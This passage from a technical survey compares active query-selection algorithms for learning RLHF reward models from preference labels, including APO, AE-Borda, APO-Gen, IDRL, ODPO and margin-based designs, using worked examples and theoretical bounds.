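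Mehta and colleagues also assumed that a response's chance of beating a randomly chosen alternative belongs to the same class of functions as its reward. So if rewards are linear in φ, this chance must be too. But under the Bradley-Terry model it is an average of logistic functions, which generally isn't linear. Giving every prompt-response pair its own coordinate makes the assumption hold, but raises d from 2 to 20,000 in the example pool.

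Das and colleagues list another, less important advantage, which is that they compare the policy with the Condorcet winner (the response that beats every alternative). Mehta and colleagues compare it with the Borda winner (the response that does best on average against a random alternative). Under the Bradley-Terry model, these are the same response, because a higher reward raises the chance of winning against every opponent.

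### Why the bound holds

Pick any prompt x. Let a\* be its best response, let b be the response the final policy gives, and let z_x = φ(x,a\*) − φ(x,b). As the first section showed, the loss on this prompt is at most the error in the estimated reward difference between a\* and b. Since θ_T is an average of estimates, its error is the average of their errors:

z_x·θ\* ≤ z_x·(θ\* − θ_T) = (1/T) Σ z_x·(θ\* − θ̂_t) ≤ (1/T) Σ γ_t ‖z_x‖_{H_t⁻¹}.

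The last inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz step from the previous section, with γ_t as the radius in round t.

This isn't yet a useful bound, because nobody knows a\* and so nobody knows z_x. But a\* and b are two responses to a prompt in the pool, so APO considered this pair in every round. It queried the widest pair of all, with feature difference z_t, and therefore

‖z_x‖_{H_t⁻¹} ≤ ‖z_t‖_{H_t⁻¹} in every round t.

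This step fails when the learner draws prompts at random. Suppose it has drawn 100 cooking prompts and draws another. With λ = 1/6,400, the cooking pair now has a width of 0.24, while the medicines pair has a width of 64. A small width for the queried pair therefore doesn't imply a small width for the medicines pair. APO would never query a pair of width 0.24 while a pair of width 64 remains in the pool.

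The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown z_x, only the widths of the pairs that APO queried. The same bound therefore holds for every prompt at once, so it applies to R(T) and not just to an average.

The remaining step is to show that these widths are small on average. In one dimension, if every query has length 1 and the matrix starts at 1, the matrix equals t in round t, so the squared widths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. After T rounds they add up to roughly log T. If the queries cycle through d perpendicular directions, each direction receives T/d labels and the total is roughly d log(T/d).

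The elliptic potential lemma extends this to queries in any directions and any order. It uses the unweighted matrix V_t, and the previous section showed that switching from H_t to V_t costs at most a factor of √κ. Since every φ has length at most 1, every z has length at most 2, and the lemma gives

Σ min(1, ‖z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}) ≤ 2d log(1 + 4T/(dκλ)), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Its proof tracks the determinant of V_t, which grows as the ellipsoid shrinks. Adding a label with feature difference z_t multiplies the determinant by exactly 1 + ‖z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}. A query with a large width therefore increases the determinant a lot. But the determinant cannot grow without limit. It is the product of the d eigenvalues of the matrix, and their sum grows by at most 4 per label. For a given sum the product is largest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so after T labels the determinant is at most (κλ + 4T/d)^d.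 It started at (κλ)^d. Taking logarithms gives

Σ log(1 + ‖z_t‖²_{V_t⁻¹}) ≤ d log(1 + 4T/(dκλ)).

The lemma follows because min(1, u) is at most 2 log(1 + u) for any u ≥ 0. APO can therefore query pairs with very wide intervals only a limited number of times before its labels cover every direction in the pool.

The cap at 1 matters in the first few rounds. In the example pool, the first squared width under V₁ is 1/(κλ), or about 113. But an estimated reward difference is off by at most 4S, because z has length at most 2 and both θ\* and θ̂_t have length at most S. One can therefore cap the widths in the proof too, replacing γ_T√κ with 4S in the rare case where 4S is larger.

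An average is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares, so the lemma also bounds the average capped width:

(1/T) Σ min(1, ‖z_t‖_{V_t⁻¹}) ≤ √((2d/T) log(1 + 4T/(dκλ))).

Multiplying by γ_T√κ gives the rate in Theorem 3, Õ(d√(κ/T)). The radius and the widths each contribute a factor of √d.

APO averages its estimates because the lemma bounds only the average width over all rounds, while a guarantee for the last estimate alone would need a bound on the width in the last round. Under V_t, widths can only shrink as labels accumulate, so the largest width in the last round is at most the average of the largest widths so far. If APO selected by V_t, its last estimate would therefore have the same guarantee as the average. Under H_t, a new estimate can lower the slopes of earlier labels, so a width can grow again. Averaging removes the need for a bound on the last width, but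 it keeps poor early estimates in the policy.

### From the 2024 preprint to the 2025 paper

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues first presented the algorithm, APO, in February 2024 in *Provably Sample Efficient RLHF via Active Preference Optimization*. They reported that its suboptimality shrinks like 1/√T, whereas uniform sampling leads to a loss of Ω(1), meaning one that stays above some constant. The abstract included no condition on the budget.

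The version for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML 2024 had the current title, *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*. Its abstract already limited the criticism of uniform sampling to cases with few labels. In the final version, published in June 2025 for ECML PKDD, a European machine learning conference, Das and colleagues wrote that uniform sampling "could lead to" a constant loss when the budget is small. Restricting the criticism to small budgets matters because their proof assumes far fewer labels than prompts.

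The 2025 abstract adds a lower bound of Ω(d/√T) that holds however an algorithm chooses its queries. The 2024 abstract compared APO only with uniform sampling, so it left open whether another selection rule could achieve a faster rate.

### What the rule ignores

APO needs the answer to each query before it can choose the next one. At a minute per label, a single labeller would take 50 hours to provide 3,000 labels. The project described in *Skywork-Reward-V2* had close to 20 labellers, but under APO only one of them could work at a time. Das and colleagues use a version that queries in batches for their language model experiments. They introduce it to save computation, but it would also let several labellers work at once.

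The rule also ignores how often users will send a prompt. In the example pool, half of the labels go to one question in 10,000, which improves R(T) but barely improves average suboptimality.

This tendency is stronger in high dimensions. With d = 4,096 features and 2,000 labels, at least 2,096 directions have no labels. When λ is small, those directions contribute most of the width, so APO mainly picks the pairs whose feature differences are longest and least like anything labelled so far. Some of these pairs may be informative, but others may be garbled text.

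Another problem is that APO can keep comparing responses even after the labels have shown them to be poor. Suppose a new cooking prompt has three responses: a good recipe with features (0.8, 0.5), a one-line reply with (0.1, 0.1) and a long list of warnings with (0.1, 0.9). Suppose also that the labels so far have established that θ₁ = 2 but have only narrowed θ₂ to between −3 and 3.

| Pair | Smallest possible reward difference | Largest possible reward difference | Length of interval |
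|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe minus one-line reply | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Recipe minus warnings | 0.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Warnings minus one-line reply | −2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

The recipe is the best response for every value of θ₂ in this range, so no further label can improve the answer to this prompt. But the two poor responses lie on opposite sides of the recipe in caution, so their uncertainties add, and the interval for their reward difference is twice as long as the others. APO would therefore query that pair first. The label might still help with the medicines question, because it gives information about θ₂. But if θ₂ does not affect any other choice in the pool, the label has no effect on R(T).

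Zhao and Jun use four pairs to illustrate their objection to selecting by width. A rule like that of Das and colleagues prioritizes a pair with a long interval entirely above zero over a pair with a shorter interval that includes zero.

However, Zhao and Jun want the reward model to rank every pair correctly, including pairs of poor responses. They criticise R(T) because it can be zero even when the model confuses the second-best response with the third-best. By their standard, comparing the warnings with the one-line reply is worth a label until their order is clear. Under R(T), which APO is meant to minimise, the comparison is worth a label only if caution could affect which answer is best for some other prompt.

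## Skipping responses and pairs whose order is already settled

A long interval for a reward difference matters only if it leaves open which response the policy should give. Several algorithms therefore use an interval's position as well as its length, so they can skip comparisons that can no longer change that choice.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for agents that learn a reward by questioning an expert. In its opening example, a robot has four steps to collect food for a person on a small grid with walls. It doesn't know how much the person likes each of four foods, but it can ask for ratings. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, whereas a learner that tries to estimate every rating equally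 well asks about all four.

Their algorithm, information-directed reward learning (IDRL), keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and chooses each query in two steps:

1. Draw several reward functions from the distribution and find the best policy for each. Among these candidate policies, take the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
2. Send the query whose answer should reveal the most about that difference.

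Lindner and colleagues rejected the alternative of picking the query that reveals the most about which policy is best, because it requires a probability for every possible policy and uses queries to distinguish policies that are almost equally good. A 2020 method by Wilde and colleagues had a similar aim, but it limited the expert to comparing policies that might themselves be best.

IDRL has no such limit, and this matters for linear rewards too. Suppose the remaining uncertainty about θ\* has covariance Σ, and the learner cares about the reward difference v·θ\*. A label on a pair with feature difference z and slope w = σ′(z·θ̂) lowers the variance of v·θ\* by about

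w (zᵀΣv)² / (1 + w zᵀΣz).

This formula, a standard update applied here to the report's setting, allows z and v to differ, so the most useful pair to label may be one whose own order doesn't matter.

The cooking prompt with three responses from the previous section is an example. Suppose earlier labels have established that θ₁ = 2 and that θ₂ lies between −3 and 3. The recipe is the best cooking response throughout that range, so only the medicines question is still open, with a reward difference between −3.6 and 1.2. However, the learner should gain more from comparing the two poor cooking responses, the list of warnings and the one-line reply, than from labelling the medicines pair. Both pairs differ by 0.8 in caution, but at θ₂ = 0, the middle of the range, the two poor cooking responses have equal rewards. The slope of the logistic function is therefore 0.25 for them, compared with 0.178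 for the medicines pair, so labelling them should reduce the uncertainty about the medicines answer by up to 40% more. APO would query the same pair, but it would do so even if the pool contained no medicines question.

IDRL did well in simulations. In one task, a swimming robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 queries, IDRL's policy fell short of the best by 2.4, compared with 11.8 for uniform sampling. Choosing queries to reveal the most about the whole reward did no better than uniform sampling, with a shortfall of 13.3. IDRL's policies were better even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

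The results were weaker when Lindner and colleagues used neural networks as reward models. IDRL was ahead on average over eight standard robot tasks, but it did worse than uniform sampling on a few. It is also slow, taking about 40 hours on the swimming task compared with two to three hours for the other methods. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained for one environment may generalise poorly to another. The same could happen with language models, because a new model may write responses that depend on a reward difference the learner skipped.

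### AE-Borda and the chance of beating a random response

AE-Borda applies a related idea to choosing prompts. Mehta, Neopane and colleagues introduced it in a 2023 workshop paper, *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits*, and the version by Mehta and colleagues that was last revised in 2025 keeps the same rule and theorem. Its prompt-selection rule comes from work by Li and colleagues on reinforcement learning.

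The Borda score of a response is its chance of beating a response drawn uniformly at random from the candidates for the same prompt:

g(x,a) = average over a′ of σ(r\*(x,a) − r\*(x,a′)).

The draw includes a itself, which counts as a 0.5 chance of winning. In the example pool, the better cooking response therefore scores (0.5 + 0.77)/2 = 0.63 and the worse one 0.37.

The score simplifies the statistics. If the learner chooses a and draws its opponent at random, a wins with probability exactly g(x,a). Each label is then a noisy measurement of a single response, and ordinary regression gives an estimate and an interval for every response. In each round, AE-Borda does the following:

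1. For every prompt, find the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among its responses. Choose the prompt where these two numbers are furthest apart.
2. Take the response to that prompt with the highest upper bound.
3. Compare it with a randomly drawn response.

Two invented prompts show how this differs from choosing by length alone.

| Prompt | Interval, response 1 | Interval, response 2 | Longest interval | Best upper minus best lower bound |
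|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10 |
| B | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.45 = 0.25 |

Prompt A has the longest interval, but its first response is clearly better. AE-Borda chooses prompt B.

The final policy is pessimistic. It answers each prompt with the response that reached the highest lower bound in any round, so it chooses a response known to be good over one that might be better.

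Theorem 4.3 of Mehta and colleagues bounds the worst-prompt suboptimality of this policy. It assumes that the reward and the Borda score both belong to a known class of smooth functions, with norm at most B. It also assumes a constant L₁ such that the reward lost by any response is at most L₁ times the Borda score lost. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ O( (L₁/√T) (B + Φ_T √log(1/δ)) ).

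Here Φ_T is the most information that T noisy measurements can give about a function in the class. For linear functions Φ_T = O(d log T), so the bound becomes O(L₁ d log T/√T), with the same dependence on d and T as APO's apart from logarithms. (Multiplying out the last step of the proof gives B√Φ_T where the theorem has B. This doesn't change the rate if B is a constant.)

The proof resembles the one for APO. If the intervals contain the true scores, the best response to a prompt scores no more than the highest upper bound, and the policy's response scores at least the highest lower bound. The reward lost is therefore at most L₁ times the distance between these bounds in any round. AE-Borda queries the prompt where this distance is largest, and the distance there is at most the width of the queried response's interval. These widths shrink on average, so the loss shrinks too. Because the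 proof can use the best round for each prompt, AE-Borda doesn't have to average its estimates, and poor early estimates don't harm the final policy.

In tests on ten random reward functions, AE-Borda had lower median and maximum losses than two methods that drew prompts uniformly. The tests used one-dimensional prompts and responses and up to 500 labels.

### Testing the criticisms of AE-Borda

Das and colleagues object that the Borda score may not be linear even when the reward is. The example pool shows that they are right. The detailed recipe and the confident medicines answer both have features (0.8, 0.1), so they have the same reward, 1.9. But the recipe has a Borda score of 0.63 because it is the better response to its prompt, while the medicines answer is the worse response to its prompt and scores 0.37. No function of these features, linear or not, can produce both scores.

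Mehta and colleagues checked part of their assumption by sampling 1,000 reward functions in each of six settings and comparing the norm of the Borda score with that of the reward. The Borda score had the smaller norm in 89% of cases with one-dimensional prompts and responses, and in every case in the four settings with more dimensions. But they estimated the norms from 1,000 points, and such an estimate is finite for any function, so the check can't show that the Borda score belongs to the class.

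Choosing opponents at random can also waste labels. In the example pool, half of AE-Borda's labels would compare a response with itself. That is easy to prevent, but random opponents are still often uninformative when a prompt has many responses. If only two of 16 responses are plausible candidates for the best, then even without self-comparisons, a random opponent for one of them will be the other only one time in 15 on average. Mehta and colleagues concede that a uniformly random opponent makes no sense for language models, since almost any string of random tokens is obviously worse than a real answer. Their language model version draws opponents from the fine-tuned model instead. Another version, AE-DPO, compares upper and lower bounds on the reward itself, which gives up the guarantee.

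The claim that AE-Borda's bound grows in proportion to κ is too harsh. L₁ can't exceed κ, but it is often much smaller. To see why, note that the best response and the response the policy gives are both possible opponents. If their reward difference is Δ, these two opponents alone make their Borda scores differ by at least (2σ(Δ) − 1)/K, where K is the number of responses. Hence

L₁ ≤ K M / (2σ(M) − 1),

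where M is the largest true reward difference in the pool. Neither team of researchers makes this calculation. It gives L₁ ≤ 4.5 for the example pool, where κ = 57 and √κ = 7.5. With two responses and differences of up to 10, it gives 20, while √κ is 148. So with few responses per prompt, AE-Borda's bound can depend less on lopsided comparisons than APO's does. But this helps only if the assumption about the Borda score holds, and in the example pool it doesn't.

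Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Condorcet winner is also the Borda winner, so it isn't a stronger benchmark there, contrary to what Das and colleagues claim. Both teams define suboptimality by the same difference in reward. The claim is also wrong for general preferences, because a Condorcet winner need not be a Borda winner. If A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but B does much better against a random opponent.

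### APO-Gen and the removal of beaten responses

APO-Gen, the second algorithm of Das and colleagues, drops the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes only that the chance of one response beating another is some function f(x,a,a′) from a known class, and that every prompt has a response that beats each alternative at least half the time. In each round, it does the following:

1. Fit a function f̂ to the labels by least squares, and keep every function in the class that is close enough to f̂ on the queries so far.
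2. For each pair of remaining responses, compute b, the largest disagreement between any two of these functions about who wins.
3. Remove a response if its estimated chance of beating some other remaining response, plus b, is below one half.
4. Remove a prompt once only one response is left.
5. Query the pair with the largest b among those that remain.

The final policy answers with any response that is still there. With high probability the best response never drops out.

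In the cooking example with three responses, APO-Gen would remove the warnings and the one-line reply, but later than it could. With θ₂ between −3 and 3, the estimated probability that the warnings beat the recipe is 0.20, and b is 0.38. The sum is 0.58, so APO-Gen keeps the warnings, although the recipe is better for every θ₂ in that range. The test is cautious because it adds b, which covers the full length of the interval, to an estimate that lies inside the interval. Once labels have halved the range of θ₂, b falls to 0.19 and the sum to 0.39, and APO-Gen removes both poor responses.

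The guarantee measures loss as a win probability. It bounds how much more than half the time the best response beats the policy's response, on the worst prompt:

R(T) ≤ Õ( √( d_E log(N T/δ) / T ) ).

N is the number of functions needed to closely approximate every function in the class. The eluder dimension, d_E, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of queries in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. A loss of 0.05 on this scale corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2 under the Bradley-Terry model.

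The proof again relies on querying the most uncertain pair. If the policy's response survived every round, its estimated chance of beating the best response, plus b, was never below one half. Its true disadvantage against the best response is therefore at most 2b in each round, and b for this pair was never larger than for the pair that APO-Gen queried.

The general guarantee is weaker for Bradley-Terry preferences with linear rewards. In that case, log N grows like d log T and d_E like κ²d log T, so the rate is Õ(κd/√T). This is worse than APO's rate by a factor of √κ, or about 7.5 for κ = 57. The extra factor appears because the general proof uses the largest and smallest slopes of the logistic function, while APO's proof uses self-concordance to avoid part of that loss.

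Removing responses therefore does not improve the bound, although it may save labels in practice. At small budgets it may have no effect. In the example pool, the best guaranteed intervals for linear rewards excluded zero only after about 1,000 cooking labels, so no safe rule based on them could remove a response earlier.

Removing responses can also rule out useful queries. Suppose two responses still in contention differ by only 0.1 in caution, while a response that APO-Gen has removed differs from the winner on its own prompt by 0.8. If the slopes are equal, a label on the second pair gives 64 times as much information about θ₂. IDRL could still query that pair, but APO-Gen cannot.

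### Comparing the width with the margin

Zhao and Jun have a different goal. Each query is a pair of responses, and the learner must order every pair correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, using as few labels as possible. This means finding the sign of z·θ\* for every feature difference z in the pool. They call |z·θ\*| the margin and assume it is never zero.

In *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* (2024), Bergström, Carlsson and colleagues had already chosen comparisons to reduce ordering errors. They derived an upper bound on the expected ordering error from the comparisons made so far, and their algorithm picks items to compare so as to minimise that bound. Zhao and Jun add a count of the labels needed, which depends on the margins in the given pool.

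The estimated sign of z·θ\* is certainly right once the error in the estimate is smaller than the margin. With a fixed number of labels, that error is proportional to the width of z. Zhao and Jun therefore look for the design λ, meaning the share of labels for each pair, that minimises

max over z of ‖z‖_{H(λ)⁻¹} / |z·θ\*|,

where H(λ) is the information matrix for one label spread over the pairs in these shares. G-optimal design, a standard method from statistics, minimises the largest width without the division. In the example pool, the two designs are nearly the same because all margins are 1.1 or 1.2. They differ when some pairs are much closer than others.

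The margins aren't known beforehand, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds. It begins with a warm-up on a G-optimal design. In each later round it computes a new design from the latest estimate, collects the labels, refits, and drops the pairs whose estimated margin exceeds a threshold that halves every round. Unlike APO-Gen, the algorithm can still label dropped pairs if they are informative about the remaining ones.

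At the end, the algorithm repeats all the queries from these rounds and fits the final model only to the new labels. The repetition is needed because the algorithm's confidence interval is valid only for queries fixed in advance, and earlier labels influenced which queries it originally chose. This roughly doubles the number of labels the main phase requires.

Theorem 2 of Zhao and Jun bounds the number of labels up to that repeat. With probability at least 1 − δ it is at most

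c L (ℓ ρ\* + ℓ ρ₀ + d Γ/s₀) + c ℓ r.

- ρ\* is the smallest possible value of the largest squared ratio of width to margin. This is the term that adapts to the pool.
- ρ₀ is 3Γ times the smallest possible value of the largest squared width. It ensures that the confidence interval is valid.
- Γ = 64(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)), where m is the number of distinct pairs in the data, and s₀ is the smallest slope at the true parameter.
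- ℓ is the number of rounds, about log(4/Δ) for a smallest margin Δ. L is a logarithmic factor, r is the minimum number of labels for rounding a design to whole numbers (of order d²), and c is a constant.

They also prove a lower bound showing that, when no comparison is very lopsided, every method needs a number of labels close to ρ\* times a logarithm, so the adaptive term can't be improved much. The gap between the lower bound and the adaptive term depends on the factor 8σ′(B), where B is the largest true margin. This factor is 1.4 for B = 1.2 but only 0.0004 for B = 10.

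The other terms are a problem because they grow like d² even if every pair is easy. For 100 unrelated comparisons with margins of at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires more than 200 million labels for the warm-up alone. Zhao and Jun use only 5d warm-up labels in their experiments, which would be 500 here. The theorem is more useful for showing which pairs to label than for setting a label budget.

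### A simpler greedy rule

Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule that needs no design. It queries the pair with the largest value of

half the length of the interval − |estimated reward difference|.

A pair's score is how much its interval must still shrink on each side before it excludes zero. A pair whose order is settled has a negative score. The intervals below are invented.

| Pair | Interval | Half-length | Absolute estimate | Score |
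|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.2 to 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | −0.5 to 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A rule based on length alone would query pair 1, whose order is already clear, while the greedy rule queries pair 3. Uncertainty sampling, an older method, picks the pair whose estimate is closest to zero, so it can't distinguish pair 3 from pair 4, although pair 4 is much nearer to being settled.

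Ignoring length can hurt performance. In a synthetic test with 100 pairs, Zhao and Jun gave 40 pairs small margins and made them differ mostly along one shared direction. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on those pairs and left many of the easy pairs with long intervals. It did much worse than every other method, including random sampling.

Theorem 5 shows how many fewer labels the greedy rule can need than APO. It considers d comparisons that each depend on a different coordinate of θ\*. All have a margin of 1 except the last, which has a small margin ε. APO does not use the margins and divides its labels almost evenly. The close comparison needs about 1/ε² labels, so APO needs about d/ε² in total. The greedy rule stops labelling the easy comparisons once they are settled and needs only about d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels for APO and 200 for the greedy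 rule, leaving out constants and logarithms. With the constants in the proof and a 5% chance of error per comparison, the totals become 9.7 million and 173,000.

The proof has a gap, however, because its interval requires queries fixed in advance, while the greedy rule chooses them as labels arrive. The interval also requires every width to be small, which here would take about 61,000 labels on each easy comparison, or six million altogether. The result can still be proved, because in this example no comparison gives information about any other. Each one is like a separate coin with an unknown bias, and standard intervals for coins allow adaptive queries and don't require small widths. This argument doesn't apply to a real pool, where comparisons share features.

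The greedy rule's choice also depends on γ, the radius of the ellipsoid, which sets how cautious the intervals are. APO can rank pairs by width without knowing γ, but the greedy rule subtracts the estimate from γ times the width. Suppose one pair has a width of 0.2 and an estimate of 1.0, and another has a width of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.1. With γ = 14.2, the guaranteed radius after 100 cooking labels, the scores are 1.84 and 1.32, and the rule picks the first pair, as APO would. With γ = 1.96, as in the usual large-sample formula, the scores are −0.61 and 0.10, and it picks the second. At a small budget, a learner therefore has to use approximate intervals to benefit from their position. Liu and colleagues caution that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

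### Ordering every pair or choosing the best response

Zhao and Jun object that worst-prompt suboptimality, R(T), ignores the order of the poorer responses. They also point out that the existing guarantees for it, typically of order d/√T, do not depend on how hard a particular pool is. The second objection concerns a limitation of the proofs rather than of the measure. A policy that orders every pair correctly has R(T) = 0, so Theorem 2 gives a guarantee for R(T) that depends on the pool.

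Ordering every pair correctly can take many more labels than a good policy needs, because misordering two responses whose rewards differ by ε lowers the policy's reward by only ε. In the example with d = 100, let ε = 0.01. Ordering everything then takes about 10,100 labels before constants and logarithms, and 10,000 of them go to a comparison where a mistake lowers the reward by 0.01. A developer who accepts R(T) ≤ 0.1 needs only about 100 labels for that comparison, or 200 in total.

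For prompts with two responses, the greedy rule still suits both goals. Suppose the estimated reward difference is m > 0, with an interval from m − h to m + h, so the policy gives the first response. If the second is better, the policy loses at most h − m, which is the greedy score. The highest score in the pool is therefore an upper bound on R(T), a connection that Zhao and Jun don't mention. A learner who wants to order every pair continues until all scores are negative, while one who wants a small R(T) can stop once all scores are below an acceptable loss.

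With more than two responses per prompt, the goals lead to different queries. In the cooking example, with θ₂ still between −3 and 3, the interval for the reward difference between the warnings and the one-line reply runs from −2.4 to 2.4. That pair's greedy score is 2.4, compared with 1.2 for the medicines pair, so Zhao and Jun would query the two poor cooking responses first. R(T) depends on how much the policy could lose by giving its current choice, which is zero for the cooking prompt, where the recipe is certainly best, and 1.2 for the medicines question.

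The order of the two poor responses can still matter in PPO, because the language model sometimes produces poor responses during training and learns from their scores. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's quality affects the language model trained with it, and suggest future work on a design aimed directly at the language model's performance.

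## Choosing all queries in advance, or from a stream of prompts

APO and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule both need each label before they choose the next query, and both can return to any prompt in the pool. A labelling project may not be able to meet either condition. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes waiting for an answer before choosing each pair as impractical, and usual practice is to send labellers a whole dataset at once. A developer who collects labels from the users of a running product has to take prompts in whatever order people send them.

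### Designs and the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

If all queries go out together, the learner has to choose a design q, which gives each comparison z a share q(z) of the labels. T labels divided in these shares add T·V(q) to the unweighted information matrix, where

V(q) = Σ q(z) z zᵀ.

If we ignore the small λI term, the squared width of z is then ‖z‖²_{V(q)⁻¹}/T. The width doesn't depend on how the labels turn out, so the learner can compute every width before collecting any labels.

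A G-optimal design minimises the largest of these widths. A D-optimal design maximises the determinant of V(q), which minimises the volume of the ellipsoid around the estimate. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that the two criteria have the same optimal designs, and that the smallest possible maximum of ‖z‖²_{V(q)⁻¹} is exactly d, the number of features, regardless of the size of the pool. At least one optimal design uses no more than d(d+1)/2 different comparisons.

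No design can make the maximum of ‖z‖²_{V(q)⁻¹} smaller than d, because its average under the design's own shares is the trace of V(q)⁻¹V(q), which is d, and a maximum can't be smaller than an average. A D-optimal design reaches d. Moving a tiny share of the labels to a comparison z changes the logarithm of the determinant of V(q) at the rate ‖z‖²_{V(q)⁻¹} − d. If any comparison had a value above d, moving labels to it would increase the determinant, so the design wouldn't be D-optimal.

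In the example pool, the optimal design gives half of the labels to cooking and half to the medicines question. The squared widths, multiplied by T, are 2 for cooking, 2 for medicines and 1.28 for travel, so the maximum equals d = 2. APO reaches about the same split after many rounds.

### ODPO

Scheid and colleagues turn the theorem into a labelling method called ODPO. It has four steps:

1. Compute the feature difference of every pair of responses to every prompt.
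2. Find a design whose largest squared width is at most (1 + ε)d.
3. Label each comparison z about T·q(z) times, rounding up.
4. Fit θ̂ once, by maximum likelihood, and answer each prompt greedily.

The second step uses the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly finds the comparison with the largest width and moves some of the labels to it. This procedure resembles running APO without labellers. The steps below start with equal shares of the labels for the three distinct comparisons in the example pool (the arithmetic is not from the paper).

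| Step | Cooking | Travel | Medicines | Largest squared width × T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.97, medicines |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 2.45, cooking |
| 2 | 37% | 21% | 42% | 2.37, medicines |
| Optimum | 50% | 0% | 50% | 2.00, both |

The travel share shrinks at each step but never reaches zero. Scheid and colleagues' algorithm starts from equal shares for all comparisons and rounds up at the end, so, taken literally, it requests at least one label for every distinct comparison in the pool, whatever the budget. They don't discuss this problem. Starting Frank-Wolfe from a small set of comparisons that covers all d directions avoids it, because each step then adds at most one more comparison. Drawing the queries at random according to the design also works, and keeps to the budget exactly.

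Theorem 1 of Scheid and colleagues bounds the worst-prompt suboptimality. It assumes Bradley-Terry labels, a linear reward, and feature vectors and θ\* of length at most 1. If T ≥ d² and λ = 1/d, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ C (1 + ε) √(d/T) × √(d log T + log(1/δ)),

where C is a constant. Ignoring logarithms, this is Õ(d/√T). APO's guarantee depends on d and T in the same way, so in the worst case the learner loses nothing in the rate by choosing all its queries before seeing any labels.

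The proof for ODPO multiplies a radius by a width, as the proof for APO does, but the width is easier to bound. Every width in the pool is at most √((1 + ε)d/T) by construction, so the guarantee applies to the final estimate without the averaging that APO needs.

The bound has no κ because it assumes that θ\* has length at most 1. Reward differences are then at most 2, which keeps κ below 10. The example pool doesn't satisfy this assumption, since its θ\* has length 3.6. Repeating the proof for longer parameters gives a factor of κ, compared with √κ for APO. When κ = 57, these factors are 57 and 7.5.

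For a real language model, the condition T ≥ d² is a bigger obstacle. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it requires 16.8 million labels. The labellers behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* produced at most 3,000 a week, and at that rate would need more than a century. The condition allows for rounding, since an optimal design may spread its labels over up to d(d+1)/2 comparisons. A method can work without meeting the condition, but then Theorem 1 gives no guarantee.

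In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) first project embeddings of questions and answers down to a few dimensions, which leaves d = 36 features in one experiment and d = 100 in another. They extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to questions where a labeller ranks K answers at once, and their method, Dope, draws queries at random from the resulting design.

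On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's preference dataset, each with two answers, Dope needed 300 labels to reach the ranking error that APO and uniform sampling reached after 1,000. Here d² is 1,296, so Dope did well with far fewer labels than Theorem 1 would require. Mukherjee and colleagues simulated the labels from a linear reward fitted to the dataset, so the test is weak evidence about real labellers. But it suggests that choosing all the queries at once can beat choosing them greedily one by one, at least when the model is correct.

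Fixing the queries in advance also lets the learner use the shorter intervals that cover a single direction. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that for ordinary linear regression with finitely many feature vectors, such intervals reduce the squared error from order d²/T to order d/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Combining a G-optimal design with the single-direction interval that Zhao and Jun use gives a similar result for preferences, though none of these papers states it. Once T is well above κd², R(T) is at most of order √(κd log L/T), where L is the number of distinct comparisons. This is smaller than APO's bound by a factor of about √d, or 10 for d = 100. The benefit disappears if L grows exponentially with d, because log L is then of order d.

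### What feedback between queries can add

Scheid and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d/√T for every algorithm, so feedback can't improve the worst-case rate much. It can still help on a particular pool, because the labels contain information about the true reward differences that an unweighted design ignores.

One use of this information is to weight each comparison by σ′, the slope of the logistic function. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that the designs of Scheid and colleagues and of Mukherjee and colleagues treat the labels as if they came from a linear model, so those designs may not be optimal under the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun's method updates the weights as labels arrive. They prove that the volume of its ellipsoid approaches the smallest possible as the number of labels grows.

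Once comparisons are weighted by σ′, however, D-optimality and G-optimality no longer give the same design. The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem then applies to √σ′·z instead of z, so a D-optimal design limits σ′ times the squared width of the confidence interval. When one response is strongly favored over the other, σ′ is small and the interval can still be very wide.

Suppose a pool has two comparisons that depend on different features. Both have length 1, and their true reward differences are 0.3 and 3. The criteria divide the labels as follows (again, this calculation is not from any paper).

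| Criterion | Share for difference 0.3 | Share for difference 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted G- or D-optimal, as in ODPO | 50% | 50% |
| D-optimal with σ′ weights | 50% | 50% |
| G-optimal with σ′ weights | 16% | 84% |
| Width divided by margin, as in Zhao and Jun | 95% | 5% |

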